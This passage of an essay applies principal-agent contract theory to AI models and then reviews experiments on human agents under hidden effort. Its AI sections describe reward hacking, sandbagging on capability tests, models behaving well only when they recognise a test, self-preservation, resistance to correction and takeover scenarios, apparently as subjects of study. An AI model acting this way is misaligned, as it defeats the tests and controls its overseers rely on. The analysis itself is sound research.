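A provider might also recognise which requests will be scored. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that detects standard test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. The client can prevent this by scoring a random sample of her ordinary work after she has received it, but she still needs a reliable judge to score it.

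### From the provider's choice to the model's conduct

The view also assumes that the model carries out whatever the provider has chosen. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that their assumption that AI agents are driven by money is "based to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers". They defend it by arguing that providers weigh revenue against cost and that models are likely to do the same, either by design or because training passes on the provider's goals.

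Conflating the model with its provider does little harm for the hidden actions in this section. Companies decide which model to run, how many tokens to allow and what to put on the bill, so financial incentives can shape those decisions even if the model has no goals of its own. But more than one company may be involved. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* distinguishes the businesses that sell AI agents from the providers that supply their models. A law firm might pay an agent company by results while that company pays a model provider by the token. The agent company then has a reason to deliver good work, but the model provider still earns more from long answers.

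The assumption matters more once the right model is running with enough computation. A provider paid by results has a reason to train its models to do what clients want, as far as the score measures it. But it trains each model for many clients, so a single client's contract has almost no effect on that training. Her payment can determine which model works on her task and for how long. How the model uses that time depends on training done before she signed, and on any aims the model acquired from it.

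## The dispute over treating an AI model as the agent

Developers decide what to reward when they train a model, which gives them more influence over it than any employer has over an employee. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the hope that developers could design these rewards so that a model never shirks, since a model, unlike most people, need not dislike work. Nobody would then have to monitor it or enforce a contract against it. Agency problems help limit the size of human firms, so firms run by such models might become very large.

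In the original bonus example, the agent's cost of working would then be zero instead of 20. The model would work without a bonus, so the principal could drop it and keep the whole 96. The provider would still pay for the computation, so it would still have its own reasons to skimp.

Hadfield and Koh do not think economists can rely on this. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text and then adjust it in several further rounds, and its goals emerge from the whole process. Hadfield and Koh write that models do optimise, but that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. Although the training concerned only code, the model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin.

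So a model that never tires may still do the wrong work. If the contractor were happy to work any number of hours but preferred speed to care, the homeowner would get many hours of fast, careless work.

Economists might still be able to predict such a model's behaviour if it had stable preferences, even odd ones. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, as the agents in contract theory do. They also cite work disputing whether those preferences are stable, and consider the evidence insufficient even for current models.

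### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Some of the difficulty arises before training starts, when developers have to write down what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a model's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, with a contract. An ideal reward function would score every action correctly in every circumstance. The paper's example of a failure is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The developers rewarded points, and the system learned to earn them by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

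Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers cannot think of everything, and covering each further case takes time and money. Current training methods cannot teach some of the things designers want, just as courts cannot verify some contract terms. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them, as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

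AI seems to have an advantage over a human agent, who arrives with interests of his own. A designer chooses her machine's goal, so in principle it should match hers. Conflict begins when the reward she specifies differs from what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it merely earns its reward at her expense, like the boat, and "strongly strategic" if it could also resist correction, for instance by rewriting its rewards or manipulating people. They consider their suggestions for strongly strategic systems more speculative.

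For weakly strategic systems, they borrow from the theory of multitask contracts. A developer of self-driving cars can easily reward a fast arrival but can hardly measure whether the car lets other drivers in. She may do better to weaken the reward for speed, just as the homeowner did better without offering a bonus. Economists' other standard remedy, selling the project to the agent, is harder to apply to a machine because it would mean making everything the principal cares about the machine's goal, and nobody knows how to write that down. Designers could move in that direction by adding broader measures. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might also lose reward when its tags cause bad publicity.

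People manage with incomplete contracts because they do not work from the written terms alone. Suppose someone pays a mover for each box he carries across a room, and a vase later appears in his path. He walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases. He knows that he might have to pay for the breakage, lose his job or damage his reputation, and he would probably feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box and no penalty for breaking the vase knocks it over.

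Adding a rule against breaking things would not solve this. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict whether a community would condemn an action in a particular case and count likely condemnation against taking it.

Language models have changed part of this problem since 2018. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can presumably predict that people will be upset about a broken vase. But the mover also has something to lose, while the prediction affects what the model does only if training has made it do so. Hadfield and Koh still list as an open question how to build AI agents that use shared norms to fill gaps in a contract, as people do.

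### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that any of the tools principals use on people would work on AI agents. Profit shares and bonuses work because people want money, but he quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could try to give a model a financial interest, but he cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. A model that works willingly doesn't need a bonus, and one that had learned to want a bonus would also have a reason to cheat to get it.

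Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, but a customer service system that misstates company policy when asked an unfamiliar question may lack the ability to answer, and offering it a reward at that point won't give it that ability. A principal who counts such errors can mistake them for the ordinary bad luck in the bonus example. But the errors cluster in unfamiliar situations, so an average taken from familiar ones will understate how often they occur.

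AI agents are also hard to monitor, because they can work faster and on more tasks than people can follow. Much of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems could check them, but Kolt notes that those systems may share the same faults.

He also describes ways AI agents are easier to watch than people. Developers can have them record everything they do, read the intermediate reasoning they write, and run experiments on them that nobody could run on an employee. The written reasoning may not show how a model really reached its decision, but a complete record of its actions would remove the assumption on which the theory of hidden action rests, that the principal can't see what the agent does. She still often couldn't tell good work from bad on a task she delegated because she lacked the skill.

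Penalties seem the weakest of the three. A fine or a prison sentence deters someone who values money or freedom. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A principal can stop using it, but Kolt warns that this may be expensive when a lot depends on it, and that some systems might resist. If a model were trained to value its freedom so that the threat of losing it would work as a deterrent, it would also have a reason to resist.

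These arguments are about the model, but fines and lost customers can still hurt the provider, which can respond by changing how it trains the model. Cheong and colleagues think the law will struggle to hold even companies responsible, because one company may train the model, another run it and a third build the product around it, and a victim may be unable to prove whose decision caused the harm.

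They also describe disloyalty that needs no motive. A broker who favours the other side usually expects something in return. A model may favour the other side with nothing to gain, because it cannot verify who its user is and processes a stranger's email in the same way as its user's instructions.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a model has no inherent values, only the objective that people program into it. On this view, misalignment arises because nobody can specify the objective completely, or because people cannot see well enough what the system is doing. This account fits the boat race, but it fits the model trained on insecure code less well, since its developers specified a narrow objective and got much wider changes in its behaviour.

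*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* draws the opposite conclusion from Kolt's. It argues that language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and sometimes deceive people in pursuit of them, and that economists already study this combination of hidden information and conflicting goals. If so, AI researchers' terms for such scheming, including "deferred subversion", describe things that economists have already defined. The paper may describe the problem correctly, but it does not answer Kolt's objection to the solution, which is that the principal may have no reward or penalty that matters to the model.

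### Hanson and the record of agency failures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the record of human agents should make people less worried about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) is a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described futures in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want and some of them come to seek influence for themselves. Hanson argues that research on agency failures gives no sign that losses become catastrophic as agents become more capable. He had also appealed to existing research in an earlier argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a small, obscure AI might improve itself and take over the world in a weekend. Hanson replied then that research on economic growth shows innovation to be mostly small and gradual.

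Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson finds it far from obvious that a cleverer agent would leave the child worse off, and suspects the opposite.

The standard contract model partly supports him. A principal who foresees what an agent will do never signs a contract that leaves her worse off than her alternative. In the bonus example, she can always keep 48 by offering no incentive, and she would keep 76 if she could see the work. She can therefore lose at most 28 to hidden action, however clever the agent is. But this limit holds only if she predicts the agent's behavior correctly, and the principal who misjudged the agent's cost of working kept less than 48.

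Armstrong replied that advisers have sometimes deposed child rulers, a loss that economists rarely if ever list among agency problems. Economists usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader objected that adult rulers lose their thrones too. If advisers depose children no more often than they depose adults, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not seem to make things worse. The reader added that the advisers in such a comparison are all about equally wise, so it cannot show what happens when an adviser is much wiser than any of them, as an AI could be.

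In 2020, Carlier and Davidson replied to Hanson at length in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large agency rents. He said it did not, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use the influence they had built up against people. Economists calculate how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what the agent does with those gains afterwards.

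Carlier and Davidson's main objection concerns another kind of disaster, in which an AI finds a harmful way to reach its goal that nobody anticipated. In an example they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In almost all economists' contract models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, and so would rule out the catalyst. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the modest losses in those models are no evidence about the danger, because the models' assumptions exclude it.

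Their other reservations were that they had found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and that results in this field change a lot with small changes in assumptions. They were closer to Hanson in thinking that computing time or some other resource could take the place of wages, and that people would soon stop using AIs that did not keep to their contracts.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that it would help for economists to add the unknown actions to their models. If an economist assumes that the agent has a harmful action the principal has overlooked, and that he gains from it, those assumptions already imply that he takes it and she suffers. People need to know whether such actions exist, which cannot be learned from a contract model.

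Hanson answered in the comments that economists build contract models to explain real relationships, in which people overlook many things. He argued that if models without such oversights had failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to add them. He therefore thought critics should either show that AI involves oversights of a very different kind or scale, or build better contract models. He replied to the complaint that the conclusions would be obvious by saying that supply and demand is also simple but still useful.

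He seems right about usefulness. Von Thadden and Zhao study agents who do not realise they can choose their effort, and their advice to the principal, such as when to keep quiet and when to explain, is far from obvious. His inference from the existing research is weaker. That research reflects the problems human agents have caused, and no human manager could have accidentally used up a quarter of the world's oxygen. It also mostly concerns the principal's own losses, whereas Carlier and Davidson note that under competitive pressure, as in a war, a principal might knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe that falls mainly on everyone else.

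### A model that can hide its abilities

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) provides part of what Hanson asked for. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead people with private information and their own interests to behave usefully. In this paper, the agent is the AI model, and the principal is a designer who decides how to reward it or what to allow it to do, without knowing its preferences or capabilities.

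If a model's choices are coherent enough, economists can describe it as if it were maximising a utility function. Bergemann and colleagues leave open whether a model really wants anything, but they expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

The designer first commits to a set of rules. The model then makes a "report", receives instructions, learns something about the situation and acts. A report can be anything from the model that affects how the designer later treats it, such as a test score, an interview answer, a plan submitted for approval, a record from a trial period or behaviour during training.

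They write that abilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". A model can fail on purpose to repair a piece of software, but it can't hand in a working repair unless it is able to make one. A high score therefore proves ability, while a low score may mean either inability or deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The model may sandbag because it understands that the score affects its treatment. Selection can produce the same pattern without any such understanding, because developers retrain or withdraw the models they catch and keep those that escape notice.

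Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which the model reports truthfully and then does as instructed. This result, a version of the revelation principle, greatly narrows the set of rules she has to search. But the rules must also deter a combined deviation, in which the model pretends to be weak, receives the lenient treatment meant for weak models, and then disobeys.

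Their sandbagging example shows what tests can achieve. Suppose a model chooses the size of an advertising campaign. The right size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the model learns it. The model always wants the campaign to be larger than the right size by a fixed amount, called its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen size and the right one. She can cap the size, and she can make the cap depend on a capability test, much as AI companies' safety policies make a model's release depend on its test results.

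For a model with a bias of 0.4 and no limit on its ability, the best cap is 0.6. The cap takes effect whenever the right size is above 0.2, and the average right size between 0.2 and 1 is 0.6. In general, the best cap is 1 minus the bias.

Suppose the model is equally likely to be a weaker one, which can run campaigns up to 0.8, or a stronger one, which can run them up to 1. If the weaker model has a bias of 0.4 and the stronger one a bias of 0.1, the designer wants to cap them at 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The stronger model would not gain by sandbagging, because it would then get the tighter cap. The weaker one would do better under the looser cap but cannot pass the test. The designer's average loss is 0.042, the same as if she knew which model she had, compared with 0.047 if she had to set one cap for both.

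In the reverse case, the stronger model has the bias of 0.4. The designer would like to cap that model at 0.6 and let the weaker one go up to 0.8, but the stronger model can fail the test on purpose and get the looser cap.

| Arrangement | Largest campaign, weaker model | Largest campaign, stronger model | Designer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows which model she has | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
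| She sets one cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| She believes the test | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.049 |
| She sets no cap | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.064 |
| She uses no model and always picks 0.5 | – | – | 0.083 |

The designer does best by setting one cap for both models, which makes the test useless to her. If she believes the test result, she does slightly worse than if she had never run the test. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, testing lets the designer do as well as if she knew the model's type. If bias rises with ability, she does no better with testing than with a common cap. If models of middling ability are the most biased, she sets the same cap for a range of models around the middle and loosens it only for those that prove they are very capable.

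They make the strong assumption that the designer knows how bias changes with ability. In the example with swapped biases, a designer who wrongly believes that the stronger model is less biased will set caps of 0.6 and 0.9 and lose 0.064 on average, about as much as she would with no cap.

When every model is equally capable and only the bias is uncertain, a capability test cannot help. If the bias is certain to be 0.2, the designer loses 0.029 with the best cap. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average bias is the same, but she loses 0.044 with the best single cap. She does better in the first case because she can allow for a bias she knows about, as she can for a known shortfall. Asking the model to state its bias would not help her choose a cap, since a model with either bias would give whichever answer earned it the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues use this kind of comparison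 to put a value on interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model.

### What the results assume

The designer has to keep to her rules. In the example with swapped biases, a test that identified the stronger model would tempt her to cut its cap from 0.71 to 0.6. A model that expected this would deliberately fail the test. The same problem arose with the repairman, because the owner was tempted to renegotiate his pay once he had done the work.

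In the general framework, the designer can make rewards as large as she likes without spending anything, since a developer only has to raise a number in a training program. In contracts with people, the principal pays for every bonus. As a benchmark, Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer with this freedom can obtain any outcome she likes from several models by scoring what they report about one another, provided that the models hold different beliefs about each other. They also design a scheme in which a weaker, biased AI overseer chooses a stronger model's rewards, and both do exactly what the designer wants. These rewards work only if the model acts to obtain them.

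Rewards can depend only on what the designer can measure. She can get the first best if she observes both the action and the situation exactly, but rewards are futile if she can observe neither. In the advertising example, she sees the size of the campaign but doesn't know what size would be right, so she has to rely on caps. These caps only set an upper limit on the model's choice, and other kinds of restriction could do slightly better.

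The assumption most relevant to the argument with Hanson is that the designer knows every possible action, though not which ones a particular model can carry out. This uncertainty is narrower than the failure to foresee an action, which is what Carlier and Davidson had in mind. A cap on advertising, for example, would not have stopped Russell's catalyst, which the designer had not foreseen.

### What the disagreement turns on

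Whether a model responds to incentives depends partly on who offers them. A client can promise money in her instructions, a developer can change the rewards in training, and whoever runs the model can expand or restrict what it is allowed to do. Kolt's objection is strongest against the promise of money. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's essay suggested treating the goals an AI's makers have given it as its contract, which no court would need to enforce. This is the optimistic case again, and it is open to the same doubt that training produces the goals the developers intended.

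A principal might be able to predict what a model will do even if it ignores incentives altogether, but only from its past behaviour. As with the repairman who worked out of habit, her prediction could fail even if the contract stayed the same, for instance after a new instruction, an unusual task or an update to the model.

Past behaviour includes behaviour in tests, and the sides disagree about how well a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a client thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to misbehave whenever it does not recognise a test. If an untrustworthy model would recognise 70% of tests, ten clean results reduce the probability that she has one from 50% to about 3%. If it would recognise 99% of them, ten clean results reduce that probability only to about 47%. Contract theorists can reply that she should remove the model's reason to hide, as the rising caps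 did in the favourable example. That works for ability, but good conduct is easier to fake, because a biased model can usually behave well for as long as a test lasts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking for a signal of alignment that is hard to fake. A model whose aims are close to its principal's loses little when she overrides it, so its willingness to ask for guidance might be such a signal. But they note that a badly aligned model could ask often about decisions where it agrees with her and stay silent about the rest.

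The remaining dispute is about how bad the worst outcome can be. Suppose an agent brings a principal a gain of 40 on each job but could cause damage of 10,000 in a way she has not foreseen. Hiring it is worthwhile only if that happens less than once in 250 jobs. If a more capable agent doubled the gain to 80 but raised the possible damage to 1,000,000, the damage would have to occur less than once in 12,500 jobs. Hanson may well be right that the cleverer agent is usually better for the young king, but the king also has to be far surer that the agent won't cause such damage.

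Using many copies of one AI model makes large losses more likely. A hundred employees tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but Hadfield and Koh warn that the copies may all make the same mistake at once. They compare this with automated trading, which probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about a trillion dollars of market value disappeared in 15 minutes.

Carroll's guarantee for a principal who does not know every action the agent could take also required a limit on how bad the outcome could be. Permissions can sometimes provide one. A company that lets a model spend no more than $10,000 knows the most the model can waste on purchases. But if the model can also read and send the company's email, the spending limit does not restrict what it might disclose.

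## Do people under contract do what the theory forecasts?

Economists can test their forecast more directly on people than on AI models. An experimenter can pay people in money, which they clearly want, and can record what each agent does while hiding it from the person playing the principal.

### A die roll the principal cannot see

*Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) is the closest thing to a direct test of the standard contract model. Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 754 students at the University of Cologne and paired each principal with an anonymous agent for a single project. The agent could choose high effort at a cost of 4 or low effort at no cost. Low effort always brought the principal 14. High effort brought her 26 five times in six and 14 otherwise, so it raised her average revenue by 10. If the two could not agree on a contract, each got 5.

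Hoppe and Schmitz ran eight versions of an experiment in which the players negotiated the pay by exchanging offers. The versions differed in whether the agent's effort was hidden or fixed by the contract, whether pay could depend on the result, and whether the players could send each other messages.

| Can pay depend on the result? | Messages? | High effort, hidden | High effort, enforceable | Principal's average profit, hidden | Principal's average profit, enforceable |
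|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 61% | 81% | 9.07 | 9.78 |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 87% | 9.49 | 9.83 |
| No | No | 6% | 70% | 6.51 | 10.74 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 65% | 8.15 | 9.94 |

If pay can depend on the result, the agent expects to gain from high effort when success pays him at least 4.8 more than failure, because five-sixths of 4.8 is 4, the cost of his effort. Standard theory therefore predicts high effort in the first two rows even when effort is hidden, but in the last two only when the contract can enforce it. The most common choice matched the prediction in all eight versions.

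Few agents in the first row's version went against their incentives, even though only 61% of pairs produced high effort and the theory predicts 100%. Of the 46 pairs, 18 did not produce high effort. Three of these never agreed on a contract. In another ten, the contract made low effort more profitable for the agent, who chose it. In the remaining five, the agent chose low effort although the contract rewarded high effort.

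In the two versions with hidden effort and result-based pay, 73 contracts made high effort the agent's better choice on average, and agents chose it under 65 of them. Another 17 contracts made low effort the better choice, and agents chose it under 16 of them. Someone who had read only the contracts would have predicted 81 of the 90 choices correctly.

The other eight of the 73 agents under well-designed contracts (11%) deviated. That is enough to change how a principal should interpret a bad result. In the textbook model, she can attribute every failure to chance. Here, about 11 of the 65 hard-working agents would fail through bad luck, and all eight of the others would fail because low effort never succeeds. Deviation would therefore account for about 42% of the failures. With only eight deviations, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 20%.

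Some of these agents may have chosen low effort out of caution rather than carelessness. The most common contract in the version without messages paid 15 for success and 7 for failure. Low effort gave the agent a certain 7, while high effort left him with 11 if he succeeded and 3 if he failed. An agent who disliked risk enough would take the 7. The principal would then have misjudged his preferences, as she did with the agent who found the work harder than she thought.

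Hoppe and Schmitz doubt that caution explains the gap between hidden and enforceable effort. The gap was no longer statistically significant when players could send messages, and messages should not make anyone less cautious. They think instead that principals were unsure whether agents had understood the incentives. Two assistants read the messages and found that players had clarified the terms in 75% of the pairs that produced high effort and in 6% of the other pairs.

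Messages also affected the contracts principals offered. When players could talk, the most common contract paid 15 for success and 9 for failure, which made high effort worth only 1 more to the agent than low effort, compared with 2.7 more under the most common contract without messages. A principal who can't ask the agent whether he has understood the contract has a reason to make that difference larger.

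Both players in the experiment knew the agent's two options, what each cost him and how likely each was to succeed, which real principals often don't know. The results are therefore quite informative about whether people choose what pays them best, but not about the harder cases in which the principal is wrong about the agent's costs or doesn't know all his possible actions. The stakes were also low, since participants earned an average of €13.44, including €5 for turning up.

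### People write contracts differently from theorists

*Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden* (Keser and Willinger, 2000) reports an earlier experiment in which agents tended to maximise their expected profit, as the theory forecasts, but principals offered contracts that differed from the theoretical ones. Three rules described the offers: the agent earned at least as much for a good result as for a bad one, never risked a loss, and made a net profit no higher than the principal's.

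The rule against losses would prohibit charging the agent for failure, even though such a charge restored the principal's first-best profit in the bonus example. If people refuse to write contracts with this charge, the agent can still earn the agency rent even when the agent could afford to pay it.

Agents, too, seem to prefer contracts that pay more for better results. In *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*, Flannery and Roberts (2019) had principals rank five contracts, and a higher-ranked contract was more likely to take effect. The vast majority of agents responded as predicted to contracts designed to encourage high effort. They also preferred contracts in which pay never fell as the result improved. The theoretically best schedule sometimes lowers pay for a better result, as in Stole's example with three levels of output. A principal who used such a schedule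 with real people could meet resistance that the formal model leaves out.

So the theory predicts how agents respond to a contract better than it predicts which contract the principal will offer. Principals can therefore lose more under the contracts they actually write than they would from residual moral hazard alone.

### When pay cannot depend on the result

Without result-based pay or messages, only three of Hoppe and Schmitz's 47 pairs produced high effort. Half of the 40 contracts they signed set a wage of 7, the wage the theory predicts. The principals earned 4.23 less on average than those who could enforce effort. Almost all of that loss was a shortfall. Both sides could see that a low flat wage gave the agent no reason to work, and a principal who paid 7 for a result worth 14 received the result she had paid for.

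Messages raised the number of agents who chose high effort to 19 of 48. Each of the 19 gave up 4 that he could have kept without anyone knowing, which is more effort than the contract induces. None of the 22 agents with wages below 10 chose high effort, compared with two of the four at 10 and eight of the nine at 14.

The principals who agreed to wages of 10 or more kept 9.1 on average, compared with the 7 that the theory predicts for a principal who expects nothing. But six of those 25 got low effort. Each kept 4 or less and would have done better by not hiring anyone.

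In that version, the assistants found a promise in about two-thirds of the conversations that led to high effort and in almost none of the others.

### What a promise is worth

Hoppe and Schmitz took their numbers from Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006), an experiment that fixed the wage at 14 and tested whether talk alone would change behaviour. The principal chose whether to take part. If she stayed out, both players got 5. If she took part and the agent chose low effort, she got nothing and he got 14. If he chose high effort, he got 10 and she had a five-in-six chance of getting 12, or 10 on average. A self-interested agent would choose low effort, and a principal who expected this would stay out.

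Without messages, 20 of 45 agents (44%) chose high effort, though the theory predicts that none would. When agents could first send the principal a message, 28 of 42 (67%) did. Messages from the principal to the agent had no such effect, and 39% of agents in that group chose high effort.

Taking part pays the principal more than staying out only if at least half of agents work. If 44% work, she would get 4.4 on average by taking part, and if 67% work, she would get 6.7.

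Charness and Dufwenberg repeated the experiment with a payment of 7 instead of 5 for staying out. This raised the principal's break-even point to 70% of agents choosing high effort. Only 25% did so without messages and 49% with them. Across both versions of the experiment, when agents could send messages, 38 of the 48 who made a promise chose high effort (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33%). Even with the higher payment for staying out, trusting an agent who had promised paid off on average, because 20 of 24 kept their word.

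These figures do not show whether promises change behaviour or only reveal what agents already intended. Agents chose whether to promise, and those who planned to work may have been more willing to do so. If promises only reveal intentions, a principal who made every agent promise would not learn who planned to work or get more effort. High effort rose from 44% to 67% across the whole group when agents could write a note, which suggests that communication does more than identify the honest agents. But agents could write anything in the note, so the rise does not isolate the effect of a promise.

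Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt. In their account, an agent who chooses low effort gets 14 − 10γτ after subtracting guilt, where τ is the probability he thinks the principal gave to his working, and γ is how strongly he feels guilt about letting her down. He works if this is less than the 10 he gets from working, so γτ must exceed 0.4. An agent with γ = 0.6 therefore works if he thinks she put the probability above two-thirds. If a promise raised his estimate of her expectation from 50% to 70%, he would switch from low effort to working.

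The agents' beliefs fit this account. In the version with notes from agents and a payment of 5 for staying out, agents who chose high effort guessed on average that principals put the chance of high effort at 73%, while those who chose low effort guessed 45%. The causation could also run the other way, if agents who have decided to work hard assume that principals expected it of them.

Later experiments suggest that people keep promises for reasons besides guilt over disappointed expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, designed an experiment to separate guilt from commitment and found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises. He concludes that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Ismayilov and Potters replaced half of the agents' messages with a blank sheet. Agents who had made a promise were more trustworthy than those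 who had not, even when the principal never received it. This could reflect a sense of commitment or, more simply, that trustworthy people make more promises. Agents in both groups were more trustworthy when their message was delivered.

The agents might also have behaved well because an experimenter was watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tests this with a double-blind procedure designed to remove concern about what an observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Reputation can't explain promise-keeping in a single anonymous round with no observer to impress, so at least some of it seems to come from the agents themselves.

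### Control and goodwill

A principal who relies on goodwill may reduce it by setting a minimum. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave agents money that they could keep or use for the principal's benefit. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum contribution. A self-interested agent would give the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so imposing one should always have helped the principal. But most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when she left the choice to them, and many of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

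The effect on the principal depends on how high the minimum is. Suppose six of ten agents would freely give 8 and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 4.8. If she demands 3 and everyone gives exactly that, she loses 1.8 per agent. If she demands 5 and everyone gives exactly that, she gains 0.2 per agent, because she gets more from the selfish agents than she loses from the generous ones.

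Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium levels of control four times with new groups of students and mostly found smaller losses of voluntary effort, usually too small to make control counterproductive. The original result is therefore better evidence that control can discourage people than that it usually leaves the principal worse off. That result also concerns only effort beyond what the contract induces, so it doesn't apply to an agent who already gives only the minimum.

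### Paying for results at work

Field studies replace the students and the die with real jobs, but nobody can observe the effort that would have been best. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) covers Safelite, an American company that switched its car windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%.

Harder work may account for only part of such a rise. Suppose half of a company's installers fit two windscreens a day and half fit four, for an average of three. If piece rates drive away the slow installers and the company replaces them with fast ones, the average rises to four even though nobody works harder. In the working-paper version, Lazear (1996) attributes more than half of the gain he measured to incentives and some of the rest to better hiring and lower turnover. The estimates changed between the two versions, so that share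 can't be applied directly to the 44%.

When Safelite paid its installers by the hour, it got fewer windscreens than it could have had, but the installers were not necessarily breaking any agreement. The lost output is best read as a shortfall that a different contract reduced. The study can't show how much of the shortfall remained, because the first best is unknown.

*Moral Hazard: Experimental Evidence from Tenancy Contracts* reports a farming experiment designed to rule out selection. All the tenants first agreed to give their landlord half of what they grew. The researchers then randomly chose some to keep 75% instead, so the larger share could not have attracted better farmers. Others kept 50% but received a lump sum, to test whether extra income alone would change how they farmed. Tenants who kept 75% produced substantially more, while extra income made little difference. The half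 share had therefore discouraged some worthwhile effort, as the theory predicts.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied teachers in rural India who were often absent. In randomly chosen schools, cameras recorded the teachers' attendance every day, and their salaries depended on it. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

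The cameras and the new salaries started at the same time, so the comparison alone can't show which of them raised attendance. The salary schedule helps separate their effects because it didn't pay the same for every extra day. Suppose a teacher receives a fixed minimum for up to ten days' attendance a month and 50 more for each further day. If he has attended four days and only five remain, he can't earn any more that month, though the camera still records him. If he has attended ten, each remaining day is worth 50. A teacher who responds to pay will come more often in the second case, while one who only dislikes being watched will behave the same in both. In a 2010 draft, Duflo and colleagues use a formal model of these daily decisions and conclude that the financial incentives alone can explain the difference between the two groups of schools.

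Some teachers stayed at home on full pay, against their employer's wishes. An economist would have expected some absence, because their pay gave them little reason to come to work. The experiment reduced absence by making attendance visible, but a photograph can only show that a teacher is in the classroom, not how well he teaches. The improvement in test scores suggests that the extra attendance brought some real teaching with it, though there may have been losses in things the tests did not measure.

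### Cheating when checks are rare

Better evidence on deviation comes from settings where an employer or researcher can later discover what the agent concealed. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment at a company whose callers raised money by telephone. The callers earned more for each pledge and could claim pledges that nobody had made. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check, and it secretly varied how many of the false claims it found it reported to the callers. Checking therefore seemed looser to the callers at some times than at others, while the researchers could still see the fraud.

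Many callers made more false claims when the checks seemed to loosen, as a self-interested agent would, but many others did not change their behavior. Callers' views of how the company treated them helped explain the difference. An employer who knew only the pay and the audit rate could have predicted that fraud would rise, but not which callers would commit it.

Some callers seem to be consistently more honest than others, whereas shirking in an inspection game is random. The experiment can't prove that these differences would last. A caller who ignored a small change in checking might respond to a large one, or to a larger reward.

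Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who altered their pupils' test answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. They found serious cheating in a small minority of classrooms, and fairly minor changes in incentives strongly affected how often it occurred.

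These teachers acted against the schools' wishes because the schools rewarded a measure that could be falsified. The theory of multitask contracts predicts that some teachers will cheat when scores matter more. To predict that most won't, it must also include a deterrent such as shame or the risk of dismissal. Jacob and Levitt cannot separate the effects of these deterrents. Their count is also a minimum, because a teacher who altered only a few answers could escape detection.

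### Pay and honesty

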